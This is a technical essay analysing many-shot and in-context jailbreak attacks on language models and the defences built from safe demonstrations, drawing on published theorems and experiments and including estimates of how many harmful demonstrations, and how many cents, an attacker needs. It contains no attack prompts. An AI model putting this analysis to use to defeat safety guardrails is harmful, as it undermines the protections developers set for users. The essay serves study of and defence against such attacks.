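*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* sets a minimum on the evidence in each demonstration but no maximum, and the argument fails without a maximum. In the earlier example of the bag of coins, the two-headed coin can never land tails, so a single tail proves that the coin is fair, and no later run of heads can change that. Similarly, if the harmful mode never refused anything, one safe demonstration containing a refusal would rule that mode out, however many harmful demonstrations were added.

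A finite $B$ means that the harmful mode sometimes refuses. With $B = 2$, a refusal is at most 7.4 times as probable in the safe mode as in the harmful one. $B$ seems likely to be finite, since people in the training text who help with one bad thing often refuse to help with another, but nobody has measured it for this theory.

The derivation starts from the lemma behind the earlier bound, which holds for any prompt $p$:

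$$\bigl|\mathcal{R}(p) - \mathcal{R}_H(p)\bigr| \le \frac{2}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{P_S(p)}{P_H(p)}.$$

The ratio on the right again splits into one factor per demonstration, which is at most $e^{-\Delta}$ for a harmful one and at most $e^{B}$ for a safe one. Multiplying them gives

$$\frac{P_S(p)}{P_H(p)} \le e^{mB - k\Delta}.$$

Let $D$ now stand for all $k + m$ demonstrations and $x$ for the final request. The demonstrations don't change the harmful mode's own risk, so

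$$\mathcal{R}([D, x]) \ge \mathcal{R}_H(x) - \frac{2}{\lambda}\, e^{mB - k\Delta}.$$

The risk comes within $\epsilon$ of the harmful mode's risk once

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(mB + \ln\frac{2}{\lambda\epsilon}\right).$$

This combined bound is derived here from the published lemma and isn't a published theorem. The 2023 paper has separate theorems for the attack and the defence, and the abstract of the 2026 journal version by Wei and colleagues doesn't mention a combined one.

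With $\lambda = 0.01$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$ as before, the logarithm is still about 8.3. Two safe demonstrations with $B = 2$ add 4, so the attacker needs 13 harmful demonstrations instead of nine. The table extends the example to larger $m$. Its last column gives the number of harmful demonstrations that brings the exact risk to 95% in the simple case where the harmful mode always complies, the safe mode never does, each harmful demonstration supplies exactly 1, and each safe one supplies exactly 2.

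| Safe demonstrations ($m$) | Harmful demonstrations needed, from the bound | Harmful demonstrations needed, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 | 12 |
| 10 | 29 | 28 |
| 50 | 109 | 108 |
| 100 | 209 | 208 |

Safe demonstrations do help in this model, and the cost they add for the attacker rises in proportion to $m$, but the attacker can afford it. At roughly 270 tokens each, 209 harmful demonstrations total about 56,000 tokens, which would cost about 45 cents at $8 per million tokens.

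### A theorem about any kind of prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a similar result for an attacker who can write any text, not just demonstrations. They measure prompt length in sentences and score each sentence on a given behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Their model is again a weighted average of a harmful mode and a safe mode, and $\lambda$ here is the weight they call $\alpha$.

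Their first theorem requires $\lambda$ to be above zero. It also requires the harmful mode's average score to be no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever the prompt. The last condition is that the two modes stay distinguishable. If the harmful mode has written any number of sentences, its next sentence must still, on average, add more than $\beta$ to the log-odds of the harmful mode. Then, for any $\epsilon > 0$, some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, and its length in sentences is about

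$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right).$$

This is almost the same as the formula for harmful demonstrations alone, with $\beta$ in place of $\Delta$. The conditions are weaker because earlier text can influence what each mode writes next, and individual sentences can supply little evidence as long as the average is high enough.

To prove the theorem, Wolf and colleagues consider a text of $n$ sentences sampled at random from the harmful mode. The evidence in such a text is more than $n\beta$ on average, so at least one text must contain more than $n\beta$. A lemma much like the one above shows that, with that text as the prompt, the model behaves almost as the harmful mode does. This proves only that a suitable prompt exists, but Wolf and colleagues also show that most texts from the harmful mode work if they are long enough, provided the evidence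 doesn't vary too much from one text to another.

The distinguishability condition makes the result narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the result covers any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing. But if a model gives a rude answer once in every 1,000 replies, at random and regardless of the conversation, no prompt can make rudeness more common, because the model has no separate rude mode for a prompt to make more likely.

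### Aligning prompts as a finite guardrail

Wolf and colleagues' second theorem covers an application whose developer has put a preset aligning prompt at the front, such as instructions to be polite or a set of safe demonstrations. It needs stronger conditions:

- The aligning prompt is a random text from the safe mode, $\ell$ sentences long.
- After any text that ends with a badly behaved sentence, the harmful mode's further sentences still supply more than $\beta$ each on average.
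- Sentences from the safe mode supply less than $\beta'$ each, on average, in favour of the safe mode.
- The variance of the evidence in $n$ sentences from the safe mode is less than $nv$, for some fixed number $v$.
- Every badly behaved sentence is more probable in the harmful mode than in the safe mode, whatever came before it.

The attacker's prompt then works with probability at least $1-\delta$ if its length is about

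$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right) + \frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,\ell + \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{v\,\ell}{\delta}} + 1.$$

The theorem as printed has $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the first bracket, but its proof gives $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. The term in $\ell$ corresponds to $mB/\Delta$ in the bound for demonstrations, and it dominates when the aligning prompt is long. The square root allows for an aligning prompt that happens to be stronger than average. The final 1 counts a badly behaved sentence that the attacker puts first so that the second condition applies.

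To stand in for the harmful mode, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B, an open chat model from Meta, to be disagreeable. For this behaviour they estimated $\beta$ at 20, $\beta'$ at 30 and $v$ at 50. With these values and $\delta = 0.1$, an aligning prompt of ten sentences adds about 20 sentences to the length that guarantees the attack succeeds, and one of 100 sentences adds about 162.

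A much shorter attack worked in practice. Text from the disagreeable copy made the ordinary chat model disagreeable after about three sentences, and the default aligning prompt delayed this by only about one sentence. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives a length that is enough for the attack to succeed but not necessarily the shortest. The experiment shows that real chat models can drift in the way the theory predicts, but being disagreeable is very different from giving dangerous instructions, and developers probably train against it less.

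A more serious limitation is that developers can search for unusually effective aligning prompts rather than pick them at random, and these might supply far more than $\beta'$ per sentence. The bound for demonstrations avoids this problem only by assuming a maximum, $B$, that covers even the strongest refusal.

Two more theorems cover other safeguards. One covers live conversation, where the model's own refusals become part of the prompt and act as additional aligning text. The attacker then has to write more, and the extra amount grows with the length of the replies. This protects an ordinary chat website more than an API, where the attacker can invent the whole conversation history. The other covers generating several answers and showing the user only the safest. Choosing from $n$ answers adds only $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences to the attack, so with $\beta = 1$, 100 answers add fewer than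 five.

### Who can respond to whom

Nothing in the additive formula favours harmful demonstrations over safe ones as such. If the attacker had to fix $k$ and the defender could then choose $m$, the defender would win. Suppose that no harmful demonstration supplies more than $A$ and that every safe one supplies at least $\Delta$. Exchanging the two modes in the derivation gives

$$\mathcal{R}([D, x]) \le \mathcal{R}_S(x) + \frac{2}{1-\lambda}\, e^{kA - m\Delta},$$

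and a large enough $m$ brings the risk as close as desired to the safe mode's. In the simple case above, six safe demonstrations would hold the risk below 5% against 13 harmful ones, and 1,850 would do so against 3,700.

A large enough number $k$ of harmful demonstrations can defeat any fixed number $m$ of safe ones, and a large enough $m$ can defeat any fixed $k$. The attacker has the advantage only because the developer fixes $m$ before the attacker chooses $k$. More general work on jailbreaks uses the same order of moves. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, a defender with a limited budget commits first and the attacker then picks the weakest point.

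The attacker doesn't need to know $m$, because they can start with one harmful demonstration and double the number after each failure. The twelfth attempt would use 2,048 demonstrations, and all 12 attempts together would cost about $9 at the same length and price per demonstration as before.

A fixed number of safe demonstrations has the same limit even if the defender adds them after the attacker's text. Zhang and colleagues' defence adds them there when a separate detector is unsure whether an input is harmful, but in their experiments it always added five. Under the additive formula, the attacker can plan for those five as easily as if they came first, although their position may matter for reasons the formula ignores. To avoid this limit, the defender has to increase the number or strength of the safe demonstrations as the attack grows.

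Some defences choose their examples to suit the prompt. Ren and colleagues' method adds clean examples to a prompt that may contain poisoned ones, with priority given to clean examples that resemble the prompt or that the model answers confidently. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) found that fixed safe demonstrations often failed against new kinds of attack, and proposed retrieving suitable ones instead. Choosing better examples raises $b$, but $m$ must still increase if $k$ can grow without limit.

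However, a defender who could count the harmful demonstrations accurately would rarely need to add demonstrations of refusals. Refusing the whole request would take less computation and be more reliable than adding 1,850 examples to it. Zhang and colleagues' defence can do this when the detector's score is high enough. Adding demonstrations makes most sense when the detector's result is uncertain, because a false alarm then only makes an ordinary user's answer somewhat worse instead of blocking it.

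### A ceiling below certainty

As $k$ grows, the bound approaches $\mathcal{R}_H(x)$, the harmful mode's own risk for the final request, so here too the attack's success rate can level off well below 100%. If the model doesn't know how to do the task, this limit could be close to zero, depending on whether the experimenter counts a useless attempt as harmful.

If earlier text doesn't change how each mode answers, as assumed, the safe demonstrations delay the approach to this ceiling but don't lower it. However, refusals in the prompt might make the model vaguer or more cautious even when it complies. In that case they would also lower the ceiling, and a fixed set would have a lasting benefit.

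A related limit is that Wolf and colleagues' theorem guarantees bad behaviour only in the next sentence the model writes, so a model could begin to comply and then stop. They note that the unit could be a paragraph instead of a sentence, but $\lambda$ and $\beta$ would then have different values.

### What the argument needs

The argument works only if $\lambda$ is above zero, but a tiny value is enough. Reducing $\lambda$ from 0.01 to one in a trillion raises the number of harmful demonstrations needed in the main example only from 13 to 36. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for Llama models at between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion for two undesirable behaviours. A few sentences were still enough in their experiment because each one supplied so much evidence.

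*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) offers some evidence that $\lambda$ isn't zero in practice. "Support-preserving" training makes harmful outputs less likely without making any of them impossible. In tests on various open-weight and hosted models, some harmful behaviour remained even with stronger filters. However, the tests identified harm by keywords, a method that can mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. A low rate of harm could also come from occasional mistakes in the safe mode, which demonstrations wouldn't necessarily make more common. Whether training can bring $\lambda$ to zero, or close enough to matter, is a separate question.

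The argument also holds only if the total evidence from harmful demonstrations has no upper limit. If that total could never exceed 10, for example, five safe demonstrations worth 2 each would cancel any number of harmful ones, keeping the risk at about 1% in the simple case.

Slow growth could protect a model almost as well. If the total grew only as $\ln(k+1)$ while two safe demonstrations still subtracted 4, the number of harmful demonstrations needed for a 95% risk would rise from 1,880 to about 103,000. An attacker could still reach that risk eventually, but not in practice, because a window of 1 million tokens holds far fewer demonstrations.

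The additive formula ignores order. Zhang and colleagues tested demonstrations spread over several turns and concluded that accumulated evidence matters and its placement doesn't. But with eight harmful demonstrations, the attack's success rate was about four to six percentage points lower when they were spread out than when they were in a single turn, so placement made some difference. They also didn't test whether safe demonstrations work better before or after harmful ones. The recency bias that Dai and Patel found should weaken safe demonstrations at the front of a prompt.

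A strong enough recency bias could also limit the attacker. Suppose each demonstration counted for only 80% as much as the one after it. If each harmful demonstration added 1 to the log-odds before this discount, together they could add at most 5, while the influence of safe ones at the front would approach zero. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the risk in the simple case would approach 60% whatever the value of $m$. The fixed set would still fail, but the risk would stay below the harmful mode's full risk.

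Finally, the attacker needs enough room in the context window. In the simple case, a developer who filled about a third of the window with safe demonstrations would leave too little space for the harmful ones to offset them. A window that holds 3,700 demonstrations would need 1,233 safe ones, or about 330,000 tokens. At $8 per million tokens, that is about $2.66 per request, or 7 cents at the $0.20 rate for stored text. Refusals are often shorter than full answers, so the real cost might be lower, but few developers would accept the loss of space. The defence is much more practical in a window that holds only 30 demonstrations, where ten safe ones would be enough.

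## What happens when safe and harmful demonstrations share a prompt?

The most direct test of the claim is a 2023 experiment that fixed the number of safe demonstrations and increased the number of harmful ones. The attack's success rate kept rising, as the theory predicts, but the safe demonstrations didn't reduce it in the regular way the additive formula requires. Later experiments used newer models, but most varied something else, such as the mix of examples in a prompt of fixed size.

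### Two refusals against ten harmful examples

Wei and colleagues mostly tested the attack and the defence separately, but in one experiment they put both kinds of demonstration into the same prompt for Vicuna-7b, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Two safe demonstrations came first, followed by one, five or ten harmful ones and then a request from AdvBench. The success rates are averages of three runs. The table's last column, calculated from their success rates, gives the drop in log-odds that the safe demonstrations produced.

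| Harmful demonstrations ($k$) | Attack success, no safe demonstrations | Attack success, two safe demonstrations | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 1% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 45% | 36% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 87% | 56% | 1.7 |

The safe demonstrations helped in all three cases, but the attack still succeeded more often as harmful demonstrations were added. Ten harmful demonstrations with two safe ones succeeded more often (56%) than five with none (45%), so the five extra harmful demonstrations more than offset the two safe ones. Linear interpolation in log-odds between the defended results at five and ten harmful demonstrations suggests that about seven would have been enough to return to 45%. At that level, the attacker would need only about one more harmful demonstration to offset each safe one, compared with the two assumed in the worked examples above.

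This supports the claim for one small model and short prompts. The experiment stopped at ten harmful demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether the defended success rate would have reached 87% with more or levelled off below that. Against an attacker who could add only ten, cutting the success rate from 87% to 56% would still be useful.

### Do the refusals subtract a constant amount?

More precisely, the additive formula predicts that the safe demonstrations lower the log-odds by $mb$, whatever the value of $k$. If the harmful mode always complies and the safe mode never does, the last column should therefore show the same number in every row.

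The drop varies between rows. It averages 1.4, and a drop of 1.4 in every row would have given defended success rates of 2%, 17% and 62%, but the actual rates were 1%, 36% and 56%. The largest gap is at five harmful demonstrations, where the refusals reduced the success rate far less than a constant drop would have.

Several simple explanations fail:

- Diminishing returns from harmful demonstrations would not produce this pattern. If $ka$ becomes some other function of $k$, that function still cancels when the undefended and defended log-odds are compared.
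- Bigelow and colleagues multiply the evidence by a discount that depends on the number of examples. If the discount depended on all the examples in the prompt, safe ones included, the drop would shrink as $k$ grew. The measured drop shrank and then grew again.
- A ceiling on the harmful mode's success rate makes the mismatch worse. With a ceiling of 90%, the drops at five and ten would be 0.4 and 2.9.

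Rounding and chance explain part of it. A reported 1% could be anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, so the first drop could lie between about 1.7 and 2.9, which is compatible with the third. The drop at five is harder to explain this way, because with about 500 requests its margin of error from sampling is only about 0.3. An unusual choice of demonstrations could have had a larger effect, and three runs do little to rule that out.

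The most plausible explanation is that the success rates are averages over very different requests. Suppose that 40% of the requests are easier for the attacker. They start at log-odds of −2.85, and each harmful demonstration adds 1.45. The other 60% start at −5.9 and gain 0.72 per demonstration. Suppose also that the two refusals subtract exactly 2.3 from every request, whatever the value of $k$. The success rates without and with the refusals would then be:

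| $k$ | Easier requests | Harder requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% → 2% | 0.6% → 0.1% | 8% → 1% |
| 5 | 99% → 89% | 9% → 1% | 45% → 36% |
| 10 | 100% → 100% | 79% → 27% | 87% → 56% |

The last column matches the measured rates exactly, even though the refusals counteract the attack equally on every request. At five harmful demonstrations, the attack succeeds by a wide margin on nearly all the easier requests and fails on most of the harder ones. Few requests are close enough to the balance point for the refusals to change the outcome, so the average success rate barely changes.

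This example has six adjustable numbers and only six results to match, so the perfect fit is no evidence that Vicuna works this way. The fit does show that the uneven drops don't refute the additive formula. A proper test would need each request's success rate separately, over many draws of demonstrations and more than three values of $k$.

### Changing the mixture in a prompt of eight examples

Zhang and colleagues tested much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but with a different design. Every prompt contained eight examples, of which two, four, six or eight were harmful and the rest were what they call benign. The text-only attacks gave these success rates:

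| Harmful examples out of eight | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.2% | 16.5% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 28.6% | 30.1% | 38.5% |
| 6 | 34.8% | 36.1% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 40.1% | 53.1% |

Zhang and colleagues found that attack success rose with the share of harmful demonstrations in all seven models they tested. The same pattern held when the attack used altered images or combined images and text. They take this as evidence that benign examples counteract harmful ones.

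The design can't establish that by itself, because every extra harmful example replaces a benign one. With eight examples in total, the additive formula becomes

$$\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} - 8b + k(a+b).$$

The slope is $a+b$, so the experiment can't separate how much harmful examples raise attack success from how much benign ones lower it. Success would still rise with the harmful share if benign examples had no effect ($b = 0$). The experiment also doesn't test a fixed defence against a growing attack, since the number of benign examples falls from six to zero as the attack grows.

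It is more informative to compare two of their experiments, one with only four harmful examples in the prompt and the other with four harmful and four benign examples.

| Model (text-only attack) | No examples | Four harmful | Four harmful, four benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 29.2% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3% | 37.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5% | 43.5% | 38.5% |

In log-odds, the four benign examples undid about a third of the harmful examples' effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fifth on Qwen3-VL-8B and almost none on GPT-5.4. When Zhang and colleagues spread the examples over several turns of dialogue, the benign ones again clearly changed the result for Gemini 3.5 Flash (36.3% to 28.4%) but barely changed it for GPT-5.4 (26.0% to 26.6%). If these figures are right, the attacker needs fewer than one extra harmful example to offset each benign one.

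At least some of the standard deviations reported for the image attacks are probably wrong. For all seven models, the values for two harmful examples out of eight are identical to two decimal places to the values for prompts with no examples, which would hardly ever happen in separate experiments. Zhang and colleagues also altered the harmful inputs adversarially, including the final request, so their results don't isolate the effect of plain demonstrations.

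### What the "benign" examples contained

How relevant this is to safe demonstrations depends on what the benign examples were. The introduction to Zhang and colleagues' paper describes safe behaviour as refusal-style responses, and their theory requires only that a benign response be more probable in the safe mode than in the harmful one. Their appendix, however, distinguishes two kinds of example that a defender might add. One pairs an ordinary image with a refusal, and the other pairs an adversarially altered image with a "benign response", which could be a refusal or a harmless answer. It is unclear from the description of the mixture experiments which kind they used.

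The two kinds performed differently as defences. With eight harmful examples in a text-only attack, Qwen3-VL-8B complied 53.1% of the time. Adding five examples of the first kind cut this to 41.0%, and adding five of the second kind cut it to 36.5%. The 41.0% result is the paper's closest test of refusals against harmful demonstrations. There, the log-odds of compliance fell by about 0.5, or 0.1 per refusal, whereas each refusal in the Vicuna test lowered them by between 0.2 and 1.1.

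The gap could come from the models, the altered inputs or the position of the refusals, so it doesn't establish that refusals have become weaker. But a value of $b$ measured on one model can't be applied to another.

### Refusals that make a model less safe

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found cases where refusals in the prompt made the model less likely to refuse, which contradicts an assumption of the additive formula. They added three refusals to a system prompt and then tried six jailbreaks, such as asking the model to play an amoral character. None of the jailbreaks used harmful demonstrations, so the experiment didn't test safe demonstrations against harmful ones.

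The result depended on whether the system prompt described the model as a safe and harmless assistant or described its task as giving safe responses. For Qwen-7B-Chat, a small open model, the three refusals raised the share of safe responses to AdvBench requests from 94.6% to 99.1% with the first prompt, but lowered it from 96.5% to 82.9% with the second. Qwen3-8B became less safe with both prompts, by 13 and 16 percentage points, when it reasoned before answering.

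Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen a prompt about the assistant's role and weaken one about its task, but their averages support only the second claim. Across all the benchmarks, adding refusals lowered the share of safe responses by an average of 0.9 percentage points with the role prompt and 4.0 with the task prompt, each with a standard deviation of 5.4. They attribute the weakening of the task prompt to examples drawing the model's attention away from its instructions. But the two prompts are about equally long and occupy the same position, so a loss of attention alone should harm both.

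Another possibility is that the examples taught too narrow a lesson. At least one of the refused requests was blunt, while the jailbreaks were elaborate, so a model could infer that it should refuse only blunt requests. Testing refusals without a system prompt would have helped to separate these explanations, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this. For a developer, this means $b$ may be zero or negative for a particular combination of model and system prompt, in which case adding more safe demonstrations wouldn't help even against a weak attack.

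### Harmless answers beside harmful ones

Under the two-mode theory, benign compliance demonstrations (helpful answers to harmless requests) should have very little effect. The harmful and safe modes would both answer a question about cooking, so the answer is hardly evidence for either.

Dai and Patel set out three hypotheses about prompts that mix these examples with harmful ones:

- The total-count hypothesis holds that the model learns a general rule of doing what the user asks, so only the total number of examples matters.
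- The harmful-count hypothesis holds that only the harmful examples matter, as the two-mode theory suggests.
- The joint-count hypothesis holds that both kinds matter, but not equally. Harmless examples might then increase compliance with harmful requests (amplification) or reduce it (dilution).

The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-20B and OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The examples appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, with the harmless ones before the harmful ones. A version of GPT-OSS-20B modified to remove its tendency to refuse wrote the answers for both kinds, so they didn't differ in which model wrote them.

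Dai and Patel tested the total-count hypothesis, under which the harmful share of examples should make no difference if the total is fixed. For totals from 4 to 128 examples, they varied the harmful share from zero to 100% in steps of 25 points. The share made a significant difference at every total for Llama, Gemma and OLMo. For GPT-OSS-20B, the differences were small, and significant mainly in the longer prompts.

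They repeated the test with two other sets of harmless requests. One contained requests that only sound dangerous. For the other, a model rewrote the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so a question about building a bomb became one about building a computer. The overall pattern held, so the models were probably not reacting to topic, wording or length alone. But with the rewritten requests, GPT-OSS-20B showed no significant difference at any total, so the evidence against the total-count hypothesis is weak for that model.

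### How much the harmless examples change

Dai and Patel next kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. This is closer to the question of what a given set of examples adds to a defence, although the set consists of helpful answers, not refusals. They fitted the results with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of compliance as a weighted sum:

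$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln(k+1) + \beta_2 \ln(n+1).$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model complies with the final harmful request, $k$ is the number of harmful examples and $n$ is the number of harmless ones. The coefficient $\beta_0$ sets the starting point, and $\beta_1$ measures the effect of harmful examples. The coefficient $\beta_2$ separates the remaining hypotheses. It should be zero if only harmful examples matter, positive for amplification and negative for dilution.

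| Model | Compliance with no examples | $\beta_2$ | Change in the odds of compliance from 31 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.03 | +12% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.01 | −4% (not significant) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.20 | −50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.18 | −46% |

The last column is calculated from the coefficients. With 31 harmless examples, $\ln(n+1)$ is about 3.5, so Llama's log-odds of complying fall by about 0.6. If Llama would otherwise have complied half the time, it would comply about 35% of the time.

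The effects on Llama and Gemma are large and statistically very clear. The amplification in GPT-OSS-20B is doubtful. Its p-value is 0.011, so a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 90 experiments if there were no real effect. But the regression treats about 42,000 responses as independent when they come from 1,404 requests, each used about 30 times. Allowing for that repetition could make the result insignificant. OLMo fits the harmful-count hypothesis, although a version from partway through its training did not.

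Harmless examples can outweigh harmful ones for a while. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied with harmful requests about 10 percentage points less often than with no examples. This happened even though the harmless examples came first in the prompt, where the recency bias that Dai and Patel found should have weakened their effect.

The logarithm limits how far this protection can go. For Llama, the first 48 harmless examples halve the odds of compliance, but halving them again takes about 2,400 in total. It also changes the attacker's side of the calculation. Setting the log-odds to a chosen target and solving for $k$ shows that $n$ harmless examples multiply the required value of $k+1$ by

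$$(n+1)^{|\beta_2|/\beta_1}.$$

Here, a fixed defence multiplies the number of harmful examples an attacker needs, whereas in the simple additive formula it adds a fixed number. Multiplication is worse for an attacker who already needs many. Dai and Patel report $\beta_2$ but not $\beta_1$, so the size of the multiplier is unknown. If $\beta_1$ were 1, 31 harmless examples would make an attacker on Llama need about 1.9 times as many harmful ones. That would make the attack harder, but with $n$ fixed, the number needed is still finite.

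### Why harmless examples might protect a model

Dai and Patel suggest that Llama and Gemma infer from the harmless examples the character of a helpful and harmless assistant, who would refuse. In the two-mode theory, ordinary helpful answers would then be mild evidence for the safe mode. This could be true if the harmful mode resembled a generally malicious speaker, who would be less likely to give a pleasant answer about cooking.

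The models might instead respond to the share of examples that are harmful. If a prompt has 32 harmful examples, adding 32 harmless ones lowers that share from 100% to 50%, which would weaken the attack on a model that averaged over its examples. The averaged formula in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* would predict something like this. The regression can't distinguish the two explanations because it contains only counts. An attacker who can keep adding harmful examples benefits either way, since with $n$ fixed the harmful share approaches 100%.

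The protection also seems to depend on the rest of the prompt. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that when very long prompts also contained a malicious instruction, harmless question-and-answer pairs raised compliance about as much as harmful ones did, especially in Llama models. The malicious instruction may account for the difference, because a model told to obey without limits could treat every helpful answer as another example of obedience. Developers therefore can't count on a long, harmless conversation history to make a model safer.

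## Does risk keep rising as harmful demonstrations are added?

Risk keeps rising in most of the models that researchers have tested, although each further demonstration usually adds less than the one before. In a few models, the risk has stopped rising. Depending on how quickly the increases shrink, an attacker might offset a fixed set of safe demonstrations with a few more harmful ones, might need more than any context window can hold, or might never manage it.

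### The 2024 measurements

Anil and colleagues made the best-known measurements, mostly on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. They shuffled the harmful demonstrations in each prompt and tested three kinds of behaviour: helping with things such as weapons and disinformation, answering yes-or-no questions as a psychopath or similar character would, and insulting people who asked something harmless. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. For requests about things such as weapons and disinformation, the success rate was still rising at the longest prompts they tried.

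On the personality questions, about 128 demonstrations were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the harmful answers. All five models date from 2023, so this count is now mainly of historical interest, and the shape of the curve is more useful.

To describe that shape, Anil and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers, or loss for short. It is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer. A probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6, 50% gives 0.7, and certainty gives zero. Averaged over many requests, the loss after $k$ harmful demonstrations followed

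$$-\mathbb{E}[\ln P] = C k^{-\alpha} + K.$$

$K$ is a floor that the loss approaches but never crosses. If $K$ is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\ln(\text{loss}) = \ln C - \alpha \ln k,$$

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The intercept, $\ln C$, sets the height of the line, and the slope, $\alpha$, sets how steeply it falls. With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations. Anil and colleagues describe the intercept as a measure of how likely a harmful answer is with no demonstrations. That is only approximate, because the formula gives an infinite loss at $k = 0$, and $C$ is really the loss at $k = 1$.

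The distinction between intercept and slope matters for any defence. With $K$ at zero, bringing the loss down to a target $L$ takes

$$k = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

demonstrations. If $\alpha = 0.5$, a defence that doubles $C$ makes the attacker need four times as many demonstrations, but it doesn't stop the attack. A defence that brought $\alpha$ close to zero would stop it. In Anil and colleagues' experiments, safety training mostly changed the intercept. The attacker can push the intercept the other way, since combining the demonstrations with a second kind of jailbreak raised the probability of a harmful answer at every length tested.

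Larger models were more vulnerable. Anil and colleagues compared Claude 2.0 models of several sizes and found that the larger ones had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. Bigelow and colleagues saw something similar in newer models, with Llama-3.1-70B beginning to match a persona after a few examples, while models with 7 to 9 billion parameters often needed more.

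Anil and colleagues also tried to explain why the curve is a power law. They analysed a simplified model of induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came after it. Two mechanisms in this model produced power laws. They left it to later work to check whether either mechanism operates in a real language model.

### A power law or an exponential?

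The two-mode theory from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* predicts a different curve. Suppose the harmful mode always gives a particular answer and the safe mode never does. The answer's probability is then $w$, the weight of the harmful mode, and the loss is $-\ln w$. While $w$ is small, each harmful demonstration lowers the loss by about $\Delta$. Once $w$ is close to 1, each one multiplies the loss by about $e^{-\Delta}$.

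The table compares this prediction, for $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 1$, with a power law that has the same loss at one demonstration, a slope of 0.5 and no floor.

| Harmful demonstrations | Loss, two modes | Probability, two modes | Loss, power law | Probability, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.62 | 3% | 3.62 | 3% |
| 2 | 2.67 | 7% | 2.56 | 8% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 36% | 1.81 | 16% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 97% | 1.28 | 28% |
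| 16 | 0.00001 | almost 100% | 0.91 | 40% |
| 256 | almost 0 | almost 100% | 0.23 | 80% |

The curves are nearly the same at two demonstrations but very different at 16. The two-mode theory's curve reaches 95% at eight demonstrations, while the power law's takes about 5,000. The measured power law, taken at face value, counts against the simple version of the theory, in which every demonstration supplies the same amount of evidence.

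However, a power law in the average doesn't show that the evidence shrinks for any single request. Suppose $\Delta$ differs between requests, so that demonstrations quickly break down the model's resistance to some and hardly affect others. If $\Delta$ followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the average of $e^{-k\Delta}$ over all requests would be exactly $1/(1+k)$. That is close to a power law with a slope of 1, even though each request follows an exponential. Fitting each request separately would show which explanation is right.

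The loss also measures only how unlikely the model is to give one exact answer, which is narrower than whether it complies. For full-length answers in Anil and colleagues' tests, the loss ran into the hundreds, so the exact text remained extremely improbable even when the attack worked. Part of the fall in loss could come from the target model picking up the style of the answers, which another model had written. The yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because they have only two possible answers.

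### Four ways for the evidence to accumulate

Let $a_i$ be the evidence from the $i$-th harmful demonstration, measured in log-odds, and let $S$ be the total evidence from the safe ones. With $\lambda = 0.01$, giving the harmful mode a weight of 95% takes

$$a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_k \ge 7.54 + S,$$

where 7.54 is $\ln 99 + \ln 19$. The table gives the smallest $k$ that satisfies this condition, with each safe demonstration worth 2 as before.

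| Evidence from the $i$-th harmful demonstration | Total from $k$ | No safe demonstrations | Two safe | Ten safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | $k$ | 8 | 12 | 28 |
| $1/\sqrt{i}$ | about $2\sqrt{k}$ | 20 | 42 | 210 |
| $1/i$ | about $\ln k + 0.58$ | 1,056 | about 58,000 | about 500 billion |
| $0.9^{\,i-1}$ | never above 10 | 14 | never | never |

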